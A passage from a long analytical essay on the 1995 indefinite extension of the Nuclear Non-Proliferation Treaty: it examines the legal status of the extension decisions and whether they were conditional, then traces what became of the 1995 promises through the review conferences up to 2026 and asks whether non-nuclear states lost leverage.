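Decision 3 used the majority's power under Article X.2, so it binds every party, including those that spoke against it. It also binds North Korea, which withdrew on 9 May from the conference's decisions, according to the Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000).

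Iraq's delegate argued that taking the decision without a proper vote did not conform to Article X.2, and said his government would have voted against indefinite extension. But Article X.2 requires a majority of the parties and does not specify a ballot, and Canada's list already showed a majority. Iraq's argument would have been stronger if its delegate had objected when Dhanapala put the decisions to the conference.

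No article gave the conference a similar power to create new disarmament obligations, which would have needed an amendment. The Acronym Institute reports that Graham told reporters the same day that the extension was legally binding and the decisions on principles and reviews were "politically binding". Article X.2 covers only duration, but Rauf and Johnson write at one point that the conference adopted all three decisions under it and so made them binding on every party. Elsewhere in the same paper, they also class the decisions on principles and reviews as politically binding.

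The five-yearly conferences are a partial exception, because the parties relied on Article VIII.3 of the treaty when they made the conferences regular in Decision 1. The basis for the preparatory committee's new functions is less clear, because the treaty does not mention a preparatory committee.

Rauf and Johnson also argue that politically binding decisions can become as binding as treaty law through custom. This can happen, but only if states follow a practice because they believe the law obliges them to. The United States describes the principles as political commitments, which is evidence against such a belief.

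A more promising argument relies on the rules for interpreting treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main codification of these rules, interpreters must take account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means. Some lawyers argue that passages in the final documents of review conferences are agreements of this kind. Decision 2 contains a similar passage, in which the parties linked three specific measures to the implementation of Article VI. If that passage also counts as such an agreement, a court could use its list of measures to judge whether a government was negotiating in good faith. The "no later than 1996" target would still not become a legal deadline, and governments can reasonably reply that they meant the list as a political programme, not an interpretation.

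### Was the extension conditional?

Iran's delegate gave the strongest reading of the link on the day of the decision. He called Decisions 1 and 2 "part and parcel" of the extension and said they had made possible a "conditional indefinite extension". He based this claim on how the conference had avoided a vote, not on any wording in Decision 3. He did not extend the argument to the Middle East resolution, whose references to the peace process Iran did not accept.

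Iran later tied the extension to the resolution instead. In an undated statement, Iran's Foreign Ministry claims that the non-nuclear states approved the unlimited extension "conditional upon" a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. At the 2026 review conference, Iran called the resolution "an essential element" of the extension and complained that nobody had implemented it in more than 31 years.

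In a related claim, reported by UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, the Arab states hold that the resolution was their reason for agreeing to indefinite extension and that it is a main pillar of the NPT. Their speeches in 1995 only partly support this. Egypt described the four texts as a package but said that it could not support indefinite extension. Lebanon recorded a reservation, Iraq would have voted no, and Libya opposed both the resolution and any extension. Algeria was more positive and called the resolution a "fourth pillar" of the results. Rauf and Johnson more accurately describe the resolution as the least the Arab states would accept in return for acquiescing. It kept them silent when Dhanapala asked for objections, but most of those who spoke did not endorse permanence.

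The order of events is another argument that the extension was conditional. According to the Acronym Institute's 2000 report, the conference adopted the decisions on reviews and principles before the extension, and many people have concluded from this that the extension depended on them. The nuclear-weapon states and their allies prefer to treat each decision as independent. The United Nations record weakens the argument from order, because Dhanapala put all three decisions to the conference in one question and the parties adopted them together. Their joint adoption supports calling them a package, but it does not make one decision a condition of another.

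The wording also counts against reading the extension as conditional. Decision 3 emphasises Decisions 1 and 2 only in its preamble and does not mention the Middle East resolution, although the resolution refers in general terms to the other decisions. At the end of Decision 2, the parties asked Dhanapala to bring the three decisions, but not the resolution, to the attention of heads of government. The resolution was a late addition, which probably explains the omission, but it would be odd to leave a condition on which the whole treaty depended out of the extension decision.

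Rauf and Johnson conclude that the decisions are "interlinked but not conditional", which fits the documents better than either of the more extreme positions. *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of American policy on the extension, calls it "indefinite and unconditional" and holds that those who wanted to make it depend on disarmament were decisively defeated. The extension was legally unconditional, but its supporters still had to accept the other texts to avoid a vote. Kimball and Rydell emphasise the integrated "package deal" and argue that extension without a vote would have been impossible if the conference had not addressed the Middle East. They may well be right, but Canada's list suggests that the extension could have passed by a vote.

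The link has affected later reviews. As the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Previous Conferences* (2026) shows, the parties stated in their 2010 final document that they had reviewed the treaty "taking into account the decisions and the resolution" of 1995. A government that fell short of the 1995 promises could therefore expect criticism at a review, even though the extension was secure.

### Whether broken promises could undo permanence

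If a group of states declared that the nuclear-weapon states had broken the 1995 bargain and that the treaty was no longer permanent, the 1995 texts would give them no procedure for putting that declaration into effect. No article of the treaty lets a review conference shorten its duration. Article X.2 provided for only one conference on duration, and that conference has already made its decision. An amendment restoring an end date would need the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

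They might argue instead that Decision 3 had lapsed because its conditions had failed. Nobody has the authority to rule on this argument, and it is unclear what would follow if it were right. If Graham's reading of Article X.2 is correct, the treaty would continue until a majority made a new decision on its duration, as one did in 1995. On the rival reading, the treaty needed an extension to survive, so it would have expired in 1995, although governments have treated it as binding ever since.

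The Vienna Convention's general rules on treaties offer another possibility. If one party commits a material breach, meaning it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the others can end the treaty if they all agree. In some circumstances a single state may also suspend some or all of its own obligations, though the treaty would remain in force for everyone else. But missing a target in Decision 2 does not in itself violate the treaty. A state invoking these rules would have to prove a serious breach of Article VI, and the nuclear-weapon states would reply that the article contains no deadline.

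Belize's delegate, who supported indefinite extension, suggested something closer to a general right of cancellation. He compared the nuclear-weapon states to trustees of global security and argued that the other parties could "revoke the trust" if the trustees broke its terms. Using nuclear weapons in violation of the UN's principles would be one such breach, and breaking the commitments in Decision 2 might be another. He did not explain how the parties would revoke the trust. In practice, each government would have to use the withdrawal clause and present the broken promises as "extraordinary events".

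A state can also stay in the treaty but do less to support it, by refusing stricter inspections, blocking agreement at reviews, or putting less pressure on a neighbour it suspects of building a bomb. Rauf and Johnson expected roughly this kind of damage, with neglect of the two decisions weakening support for the whole non-proliferation regime. Bangladesh's delegate warned that even a few countries could diminish the treaty if they felt it had failed to live up to its purpose.

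## What became of the promises, 1995–2026

Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force. Neither the fissile material treaty nor the Middle East zone exists. The five nuclear-weapon states together have far fewer warheads than in 1995, though the world total has started to rise again. The review conferences have met roughly on schedule but agreed on a final document only twice, in 2000 and 2010.

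### The test ban

China exploded a nuclear device on 15 May 1995, four days after the parties had asked the nuclear-weapon states for "utmost restraint" on testing. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would resume tests in the Pacific, and it carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996. China carried out three more tests before declaring a moratorium in July 1996. Neither government had clearly broken its word, because "utmost restraint" did not mean a halt and both said they would sign a test ban when it was ready, but many non-nuclear states thought the tests broke the spirit of the promise.

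Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament had a nearly complete text of the test-ban treaty by the summer of 1996. India rejected it because it contained no timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons and could not take effect until India had ratified it. The talks ended on 9 August without unanimity, according to *30 years later* (2026), an article from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where one country could not block it, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. President Clinton signed it two weeks later. Governments had met the one firm disarmament deadline in the 1995 package more than three months early.

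The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has an unusually strict condition for taking effect. An annex lists 44 states that had nuclear reactors when the negotiators wrote it, and all of them must ratify, so any one can block the treaty. Russia, Britain and China insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel, so that those three could not go on testing while everyone else stopped.

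Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) before it can take effect have not done so. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names them. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"), an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, presents the revocation as a way of matching the United States, where the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, but it is not one of the 44, so its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect.

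Governments have nevertheless followed the ban more closely than its legal status would suggest. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to run the treaty, told the General Assembly in August 2026 that the world had seen more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea between 2006 and 2017. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has announced an explosion since China's last one in July 1996. More than 90 per cent of the monitoring network's 337 planned facilities are in operation, according to Kommersant, even though the treaty is not in force.

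This restraint has looked less secure since 30 October 2025, when Trump said that the United States would resume testing to keep up with Russia and China. He accused both of testing in secret, which they deny, and Russia threatened to resume as well. At the 2026 review conference the American delegation alleged that China had conducted a prohibited test in 2020. It also tried to remove support for the CTBT from the draft document, but Flatoff and Kimball report that the many states that favour the treaty kept the wording in. At the end of August 2026 UN officials were still warning against a resumption and had not condemned any new explosion.

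### Fissile material

In Decision 2, the parties called for talks on a fissile material ban. The Conference on Disarmament already had a mandate for these talks, which the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon had worked out in March 1995. Shannon got agreement by leaving open whether the ban would cover existing stocks as well as future production. That question has been at the centre of the dispute ever since, because Pakistan wants existing stocks included. It believes a ban on new production alone would make India's larger stock a permanent advantage.

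The Conference set up a negotiating committee in August 1998, after India and Pakistan had tested, and the committee met for a few weeks. The Conference could not agree to renew it the following year, partly because China and Russia wanted parallel talks on weapons in space. In 2000 the parties to the NPT called for a treaty within five years. In May 2009 the Conference adopted a programme of work that included the negotiations, but Pakistan blocked its implementation and has opposed starting talks on the Shannon mandate ever since. Expert groups have studied possible terms, but the Conference has held no negotiations on the treaty since 1998.

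Four of the five nuclear-weapon states have stopped producing fissile material for weapons and said so publicly. France has also dismantled its production plants. China is widely thought to have stopped in the late 1980s but has never formally declared it. According to the United Nations, the first draft of the 2026 review document mentioned moratoriums on production and the dismantling or conversion of production facilities, but the final version mentioned neither.

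### Warheads

Estimates of the world's nuclear warheads in 1995 range from about 30,000 to 40,000, depending mostly on how many retired Russian warheads they include. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12,241 in January 2025, nine-tenths of them American or Russian, according to an AFP report carried by Geo News (2026). The total therefore fell by about 60 to 70 per cent.

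Most of the cuts in nuclear weapons came from the United States and Russia, through bilateral treaties and each country's own decisions to retire Cold War weapons. They carried out START I by 2001. START II never took effect, but a later treaty, New START, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads by February 2018. Each eventually went below the level from around 1970 that Bunn had used as a yardstick in 1994. The comparison slightly overstates their reductions, because New START did not limit warheads in storage and counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Britain and France also made cuts, and France scrapped its land-based missiles.

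Warhead numbers have since started to rise. SIPRI's total for January 2025 was about 120 higher than the year before, though revised estimates may explain part of the difference. China, which had a few hundred warheads in 1995, had at least 600 by SIPRI's count and was adding about 100 a year. Britain, which had planned to come down to 180 warheads, announced in 2021 that it would raise its ceiling to 260. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that France has also announced an expansion. New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. When the review conference opened that April, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the number of warheads was rising "for the first time in decades", according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026).

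A non-nuclear state judging the record in 2010 would have seen large cuts and a new treaty. In 2026 it would still see fewer warheads than in 1995, but no agreed limits on the two largest arsenals and plans to expand several others.

### Members, inspections and exporters

The parties did better on the commitments that fell mainly on non-nuclear states. Membership has grown by 13 since 1995, with Brazil and Cuba among the states that joined. In 1997, in response to Iraq's hidden programme, the IAEA's board approved a model "additional protocol" that lets inspectors ask for information about, and access to, places that a state has not declared as nuclear sites. By the 2010 review, 166 states had comprehensive inspection agreements in force and 102 were applying an additional protocol, according to texts reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*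 (2026). The protocol is voluntary, as the 2010 document confirms.

Exporters agreed in 1995 to require full-scope safeguards as a condition of any new nuclear supply. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the 45 governments that coordinated export rules, exempted India at the request of the United States. India had nuclear weapons, had never joined the NPT, and opened only some of its reactors to inspectors. Many non-nuclear NPT members complained that India had received the benefits of membership without the obligations. China also sold Pakistan more reactors, claiming that an agreement from before it joined the Group covered them. The 2010 conference repeated the 1995 condition despite these exceptions.

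In 1995 the parties agreed only to consider further steps on security assurances, and they have discussed them at almost every meeting since. The nuclear-weapon states have made some binding promises through protocols to regional treaties, such as the one for Africa, which the United States has not ratified. There is still no general treaty. The 1994 assurances to Ukraine are the strongest evidence against relying on political promises in this field, since Russia, one of the three states that gave them, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

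### The Middle East zone

Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates had joined the NPT by 1997, which left Israel as the only state in the Middle East outside it. Nobody made any formal progress on the zone for the next thirteen years. At the 2010 review, Egypt and the other Arab states got a specific commitment for the first time, under which the UN Secretary-General and the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution were to convene a conference in 2012 on establishing the zone, with all the states of the region attending.

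The sponsors took until October 2011 to appoint an organiser, the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava, and to choose Finland as host. On 23 November 2012 the United States announced that the conference could not take place, citing conditions in the region and the lack of agreement among its states on how to hold it. Iran had said it would attend, but Israel had not committed to it. Russia thought the sponsors should have set a new date. The following April, Egypt walked out of an NPT preparatory meeting in protest.

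Laajava then brought Israeli and Arab diplomats together for several rounds of informal talks in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014. Israel wanted the agenda to cover regional security in general, including conventional threats, while the Arab states wanted to discuss the zone. The talks stopped without a date for the conference, and the dispute prevented agreement at the 2015 review.

In 2018 the Arab states turned to the General Assembly, where they needed only a majority. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to convene a conference every year until the states of the region conclude a treaty creating the zone. Israel and the United States voted against the request and have not attended. The first session met in New York in November 2019. The pandemic prevented a session in 2020, but annual meetings resumed afterward. Delegates have adopted rules of procedure and discussed what the treaty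 should contain, but they cannot create the zone without Israel.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards, and on 28 February 2026 they began a second war against Iran. Flatoff and Kimball report that several delegations at the 2026 review conference cited the war as a reason to move faster on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

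### The reviews of 2000, 2005 and 2010

The 2000 review conference produced the most detailed disarmament commitments the parties had yet agreed on, even though India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, the US Senate had rejected the test ban treaty, and Washington was planning missile defences that Russia and China opposed. Seven governments calling themselves the New Agenda Coalition, among them South Africa, Mexico and Egypt, negotiated the text directly with the five nuclear-weapon states.

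The result was a list of thirteen "practical steps". In the best known, the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their nuclear arsenals completely, which went beyond the promise in Article VI to negotiate. Other steps were easier to check, including bringing the test ban into force early, concluding a fissile material treaty within five years, fully implementing START II, and preserving the 1972 treaty between Russia and the United States that limited missile defences. The United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty in 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. Five years after the list was agreed, the test ban was still not in force and the fissile material treaty had not been concluded.

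Disputes over the 2000 commitments then caused the 2005 conference to fail. The Bush administration did not want the United States judged against commitments it had rejected, so it resisted an agenda that referred to the 2000 outcome. Egypt insisted on the reference. Iran, whose secret enrichment plant had come to light in 2002, objected to wording that would have singled it out. The delegates spent more than half of the four weeks arguing over the agenda and the committees' work, and had no time left to negotiate a substantive document. It would be unfair to blame a single country, though the American and Egyptian positions caused most of the delay.

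Barack Obama's support for a world without nuclear weapons, and the New START treaty that he and Russia's president had signed in April 2010, made the 2010 review conference easier. It ended with a 64-point action plan, with 22 points on disarmament and the rest on non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The five nuclear-weapon states were to report on their progress in 2014, and did. The plan set few other dates apart from 2012 for a conference on the Middle East.

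At the 2010 conference, the last to succeed, the parties could agree only on the future. The Briefing Book reprints the final document's review of the previous five years, with a note describing the review as the responsibility of the conference's president, reflecting "to the best of his knowledge" what had taken place. So governments had not agreed on whether the nuclear-weapon states were keeping the treaty. In 1985 they had agreed on an unfavourable assessment.

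### The failures of 2015 and 2022

The 2015 draft would have required the Secretary-General to convene the Middle East conference by March 2016, even if the region's states had not agreed on its agenda. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected this requirement on 22 May, the last day of the review conference. Israel, attending as an observer, had opposed it. The draft's disarmament section had already disappointed many non-nuclear states, and some said they would have accepted the text only to save consensus.

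The pandemic delayed the next conference from 2020 to August 2022. Russian troops had by then occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, and Russia alone rejected the final draft, objecting to its references to the plant. The conference did set up a working group on improving the review process, but the group met in 2023 and could not agree on recommendations. At the last preparatory meeting, in spring 2025, the chair offered a draft decision on improving the process, which also failed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*. The parties also sent no recommendations to the 2026 conference, although in 1995 they had given the preparatory committee its new role largely so that it could make them.

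### The 2026 conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, two months after the start of the war on Iran. On the opening day the United States objected at length to Iran becoming one of the conference's 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial role. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, published a first draft unusually early to leave time for bargaining. It was 13 pages long, and the last version was eight.

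The dispute between those two countries centered on one paragraph of the final draft. It expressed serious concern about "unresolved non-compliance" with safeguards agreements in general terms, then stressed that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". It was the only paragraph still in brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities had been removed.

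Viet had cut a great deal to get that far. The main changes between the early drafts and the last one were these:

| Subject | Early drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control talks | Urgent disarmament, and a call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START | "Constructive dialogue" that could help future discussions |
| The 1995 extension | Indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons | Gone |
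| Arsenals | Criticism of modernisation and expansion | Gone |
| Test ban | Support for the CTBT, and references to low-yield and subcritical tests | Support for the CTBT only |
| Nuclear sharing | Concern about possible new arrangements | Gone |
| North Korea | Concern about its weapons programme | Gone |
| Zaporizhzhia | The IAEA's five safety principles for the plant | General wording on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities |
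| Iran | Its non-compliance, and the attacks on its facilities | One bracketed paragraph |
| Reports by the nuclear-weapon states | Presentation and open discussion in every review cycle | A "private plenary" in the next cycle only |

Non-nuclear states have repeated the sentence about indefinite possession for years to deny that the 1995 extension, by making the treaty permanent, gave the five nuclear-weapon states a permanent right to their weapons. Removing the sentence changes nothing in law, but the nuclear-weapon states evidently preferred a document without it.

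The disarmament wording that the five jointly removed included a call to begin negotiations and, according to Chatham House, milder requests for transparency. Other cuts served particular governments. Russia objected to the paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia. Sethi and Samudra (2026) found that the text on nuclear sharing, in which an ally hosts another country's weapons or takes part in planning their use, was a neutral mention of "existing and evolving" arrangements by the third revision and was gone by the fourth. They connect this with France, whose president had announced nuclear cooperation with eight European partners less than two months before the conference. Observers from Reaching Critical Will, quoted by InDepthNews (2026), said that the document "conveys the sense that it was written by the nuclear-armed States".

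On the last afternoon Viet announced that he would not put the draft forward. If he had, either Iran or the United States would have had to object in public, depending on the wording. He told reporters that no state had blocked consensus, since he had never asked for it. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the members "hostage" and suggested that the review conferences might have lost their relevance. Iran's delegate answered that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked one without them.

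The Iran dispute was the immediate cause of the draft's failure, but the draft might well have failed anyway. South Korea and Japan were unhappy about the missing paragraph on North Korea, several European states were unhappy about Zaporizhzhia, and most non-nuclear states were unhappy about disarmament. Elbahtimy, who was there, found that many of the treaty's traditional supporters were indifferent to the weakened text.

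The United States then proposed saving the section on strengthening the review process by adopting it as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but China called it selective, and Chatham House reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked it. The Netherlands had proposed bringing the next conference forward to 2030, with two preparatory meetings instead of three, but this got little support. The parties agreed to hold preparatory meetings in 2028, 2029 and 2030 and a conference in New York in 2031. The five-yearly schedule from Decision 1 therefore continues, but hardly anything else in that decision produced a result this time.

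Opinions differ on how much this matters. Some diplomats had argued beforehand that the treaty works from day to day without an agreed document. Elbahtimy calls this "self-soothing" and thinks that a treaty's strength depends on the political authority its members give it. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment describes the treaty as "not broken, but bent". He finds some reassurance in members' continued attachment to it sixteen years after their last agreed document. Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the failed text would have formally reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010, so the parties lost a chance to confirm even their old promises.

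Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, which deadlocked the meetings of 2015, 2022 and 2026. Following this advice would have prevented the deadlock in 2022 and perhaps in 2026. The advice is harder to apply to the Middle East, because the parties adopted the resolution on the zone as part of the 1995 package, and Egypt would be unlikely to accept moving the subject to another forum.

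*The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by UNIDIR on 25 November, found that the conference's divisions remained in all three areas of the treaty: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

### A second treaty, and threats to leave the first

Many non-nuclear states responded to the lack of progress by writing their own treaty. After three international conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, they started negotiations through the General Assembly, where the nuclear-weapon states could not block them. On 7 July 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021.

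The five nuclear-weapon states did not take part. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will make the weapons less legitimate over time. Its opponents, including most NATO governments, say it ignores the security reasons for having them and distracts from the NPT.

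The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons includes a disarmament deadline, which the non-nuclear states had failed to get in 1995. A nuclear-armed state that joins must destroy its weapons under a plan with a time limit, which the members have set at ten years, with a possible extension. The treaty has unlimited duration and requires twelve months' notice for withdrawal, compared with three under the NPT. Many of the governments that had complained for decades about the NPT's permanence chose permanence for this treaty too, though its prohibition applies equally to all members.

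The nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). South Africa, whose proposal had shaped the 1995 package, presided. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said rising tensions were no reason to delay disarmament, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). Delegates were working on a plan for the next five years.

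No member has left the NPT in protest at slow disarmament. The recent threats to leave have come from Iran, for other reasons. In January 2020 its foreign minister said that Iran would withdraw if European governments took the dispute over its nuclear programme to the Security Council. Members of parliament began preparing a withdrawal bill after the attacks on Iran in June 2025. In September 2026, 130 members, a minority of the 290-seat parliament, signed a statement on withdrawal, but the country's highest leaders would in practice make the decision.

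Other governments have talked about acquiring nuclear weapons without formally threatening to withdraw. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 and again in 2023 that his country would have to match an Iranian bomb. Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, said in January 2023 that his country might build its own weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later, in a joint declaration with the United States, he reaffirmed South Korea's obligations under the NPT, and Washington promised to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning.

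## Whether non-nuclear states lost leverage

Many non-nuclear governments conclude from this record that in 1995 they gave up their best means of pressing for disarmament. On the day of the decision, Malaysia's delegate called the extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear-weapon states, and Indonesia's said it would take the urgency out of Article VI. Rydell's *The 1995 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Review and Extension Conference* (2005) found that many non-nuclear states felt they had lost "leverage".

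Rauf (2020), in *25 Years After the Indefinite Extension of The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, writes that the warnings of broken promises and lost leverage have come true, and that many supporters of permanence now accept this, including Dhanapala, who helped secure the extension.

The complaint is an argument with four premises:

1. Article X.2 gave the non-nuclear states a decision that they could withhold.
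2. Their threat to withhold it was credible.
3. They exchanged it for promises that carried no penalty.
4. The nuclear-weapon states have since delivered less than a renewable treaty would have secured.

### What they could withhold

The non-nuclear states controlled the decision as a group, since any option needed 90 of the 178 votes and the nuclear-weapon states had only five. But most non-nuclear states wanted the treaty to be permanent. Canada's proposal for indefinite extension had 111 sponsors. Even if these included all five nuclear-weapon states, at least 106 of the 173 non-nuclear parties, or about three in five, were sponsors.

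In an oral history published by ADST, an archive of US diplomats' recollections, an American diplomat thought that probably no more than 15 or 20 governments had pushed for a limited term, but Indonesia's ambassador counted 38 or more opponents. On either figure, the critics could not have stopped the extension. They could only refuse to adopt it without a vote.

However, the majority was less solid than the list suggests. Rauf sat through the final meeting with the 111 signed declarations in a briefcase under his seat, ready to hand them to his head of delegation if governments backed out. He writes that they might have done so partly because the nuclear-weapon states had not promised enough. According to Onderco and Nuti, the former officials who met in Rotterdam in 2018 thought the sponsors would not have honoured their signatures without some concessions. If 22 sponsors had defected,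 the majority would have been in doubt, so governments that wanted a permanent treaty also had some leverage.

The behaviour of the nuclear-weapon states is the best evidence that the vote affected them. China had planned a nuclear test for early May 1995, and a Western delegate quoted by the Acronym Institute said diplomats had to work to persuade the Chinese military to wait until the conference was over. The Pentagon reportedly had permission to reopen the question of whether a test ban should allow small explosions, but only once the extension was secure. The Rotterdam participants recalled that the five nuclear-weapon states had been willing to accept new obligations before the conference, especially on security assurances, but not as part of the reviews that followed it.

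This supports the complaint, though a postponed test and a postponed argument are small gains. France, the United States and Britain made a larger concession on testing after the extension, when the vote could no longer influence them. All three had wanted the test-ban treaty to permit very small explosions. By mid-August 1995 France and the United States had agreed to ban explosions of any size, and Britain followed in September. The Acronym Institute describes France's offers as an attempt to limit the damage from boycotts and protests over its Pacific tests. The vote on extension did give the non-nuclear states leverage, but it was not their only source of pressure.

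### Whether the threat was credible

Few governments could credibly threaten to let the treaty end. Belarus had given up the Soviet weapons on its territory. According to the United Nations (1995) summary record, its delegate asked the conference to imagine the Soviet break-up without the treaty and warned that similar situations might arise again. Italy and Switzerland had led the opposition to unlimited duration in 1967, but both came to the 1995 conference in favour of it. Italy now considered the spread of nuclear weapons, possibly to terrorists, a greater danger than the arms race. Switzerland expected treaties banning nuclear tests and the production of fissile material to be in force by 2000, but did not make its support conditional on them.

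Dissatisfaction over disarmament did not always lead governments to oppose making the treaty permanent. The Acronym Institute found that Ireland, the Marshall Islands and the Philippines were highly critical of aspects of the treaty but still wanted to extend it indefinitely.

Some of the governments most willing to use the vote were poorly placed to do so. Rauf told Onderco in an interview that Mexico lost any leverage it might have had when the United States rescued the peso. Iran, Indonesia and South Africa all had an interest in nuclear trade, and the larger nuclear powers implied that an insecure treaty would end it. Marín Bosch said the non-aligned states used to play in the stadium of the Cold War and were now playing in "Yankee Stadium". During the Cold War, a non-aligned government under pressure from one superpower could turn to the other, but in 1995 Washington and Moscow were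 campaigning together for indefinite extension.

A threat to choose a rolling extension was more believable, because a government could vote for the automatic version without much fear about its neighbours. Rauf and Johnson report that some states considered that version "tantamount to indefinite". Dhanapala himself had favoured a rolling 25-year term, according to the Rotterdam participants.

South Africa's paper of January 1995 described a stricter version, with a vote before each new period, which interested several delegations. The Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* explains that the paper was a legal analysis, and that others mistook it for the position of the South African government, which had not yet considered the question.

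But the automatic version was a weak bargaining tool. If the treaty was almost certain to continue, the nuclear-weapon states had little reason to make concessions in return for permanence. They also faced no organised demand for a rolling term until the conference was half over. Dhanapala told Onderco that the Western states had offered no compromise and the non-aligned states had not formulated an alternative. The second premise is therefore false if the threat was to end the treaty. It is plausible if the threat was to choose a rolling extension, but the critics did not unite in time to make that threat.

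### What they received

The third premise is the strongest, because the 1995 package contains no penalty for breaking its promises. The word "exchanged" needs qualifying, though, because most of the majority that gave up the renewal decision wanted to give it up. The critics lacked the votes to keep it, so they gave up only the chance to record their opposition in a vote.

In return, the non-nuclear states received a package that went well beyond Article VI, including a date for the test ban and regular reviews. The Western nuclear powers tried and failed to keep out the phrase about "eliminating" nuclear weapons. The Acronym Institute thought the critics had avoided "almost certainly, an empty-handed defeat", partly because of their stubbornness over a secret ballot.

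The non-nuclear states could probably have got more in return for the extension. Mexico wanted the nuclear-weapon states to stop testing until the test ban took effect, but France and China got this weakened to "utmost restraint". Senior British officials later said everyone in New York had understood that wording to allow Chinese tests. A representative of the developing countries at the Geneva talks told the Acronym Institute afterwards that they should have held out for the stronger wording. Mexico had helped to block the 1990 review conference's declaration over the test ban, but in 1995 it could not risk the extension.

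According to the Acronym Institute, the nuclear powers agreed to a 1996 date for the test ban only after heavy pressure on France, and Mexico's insistence played a large part. Negotiators met that date. Since pressure had worked in this case, the non-nuclear states could reasonably complain that they had used their leverage badly, whether or not they should have kept it.

### If the next decision had come in 2020

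The fourth premise depends on what would have happened under a different treaty, which nobody can observe. The most likely alternative was Indonesia's proposed rolling extension. Its first 25-year period would have ended in 2020, when the parties would have held a review and extension conference. A second period would then have begun unless a majority "decided otherwise".

By then the non-nuclear states had plenty to complain about, and in 2017, 122 governments had voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, more than the 96 needed for a majority of the NPT's parties. But supporting a ban on everyone's weapons is different from voting to release one's neighbours from the NPT. Indonesia's phrase "decided otherwise" might also have let a majority choose a shorter period, such as five years, and that threat would have been easier to use.

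To avoid it, the United States and China could have ratified the test ban, and all five nuclear-weapon states could have reported in more detail on their arsenals or given binding security assurances. They could not have kept their other promises alone. India, Israel and Pakistan could each hold up at least one of them, and as non-members of the NPT would have had no stake in the vote. The US Senate, which had already refused to consent to ratifying the test ban, would also have had to change its position.

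A 25-year term also leaves long stretches without much pressure. A 2020 renewal decision would have seemed remote when the United States rejected the test ban in 1999 and left the missile defence treaty in 2002. In the NPT's first term, too, test-ban negotiations and updated security assurances came only in the fifteen months before the extension conference. The end of the Cold War also explains much of that late progress, and relations among the nuclear-weapon states were far worse in 2020.

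The pandemic delayed the 2020 review conference by two years, which would have caused a further problem under the version in South Africa's paper. The parties would have needed a vote to begin the new period but could not have met to hold one, and lawyers could have argued for two years about whether the treaty was still in force. Under Indonesia's automatic version, the treaty would presumably have continued.

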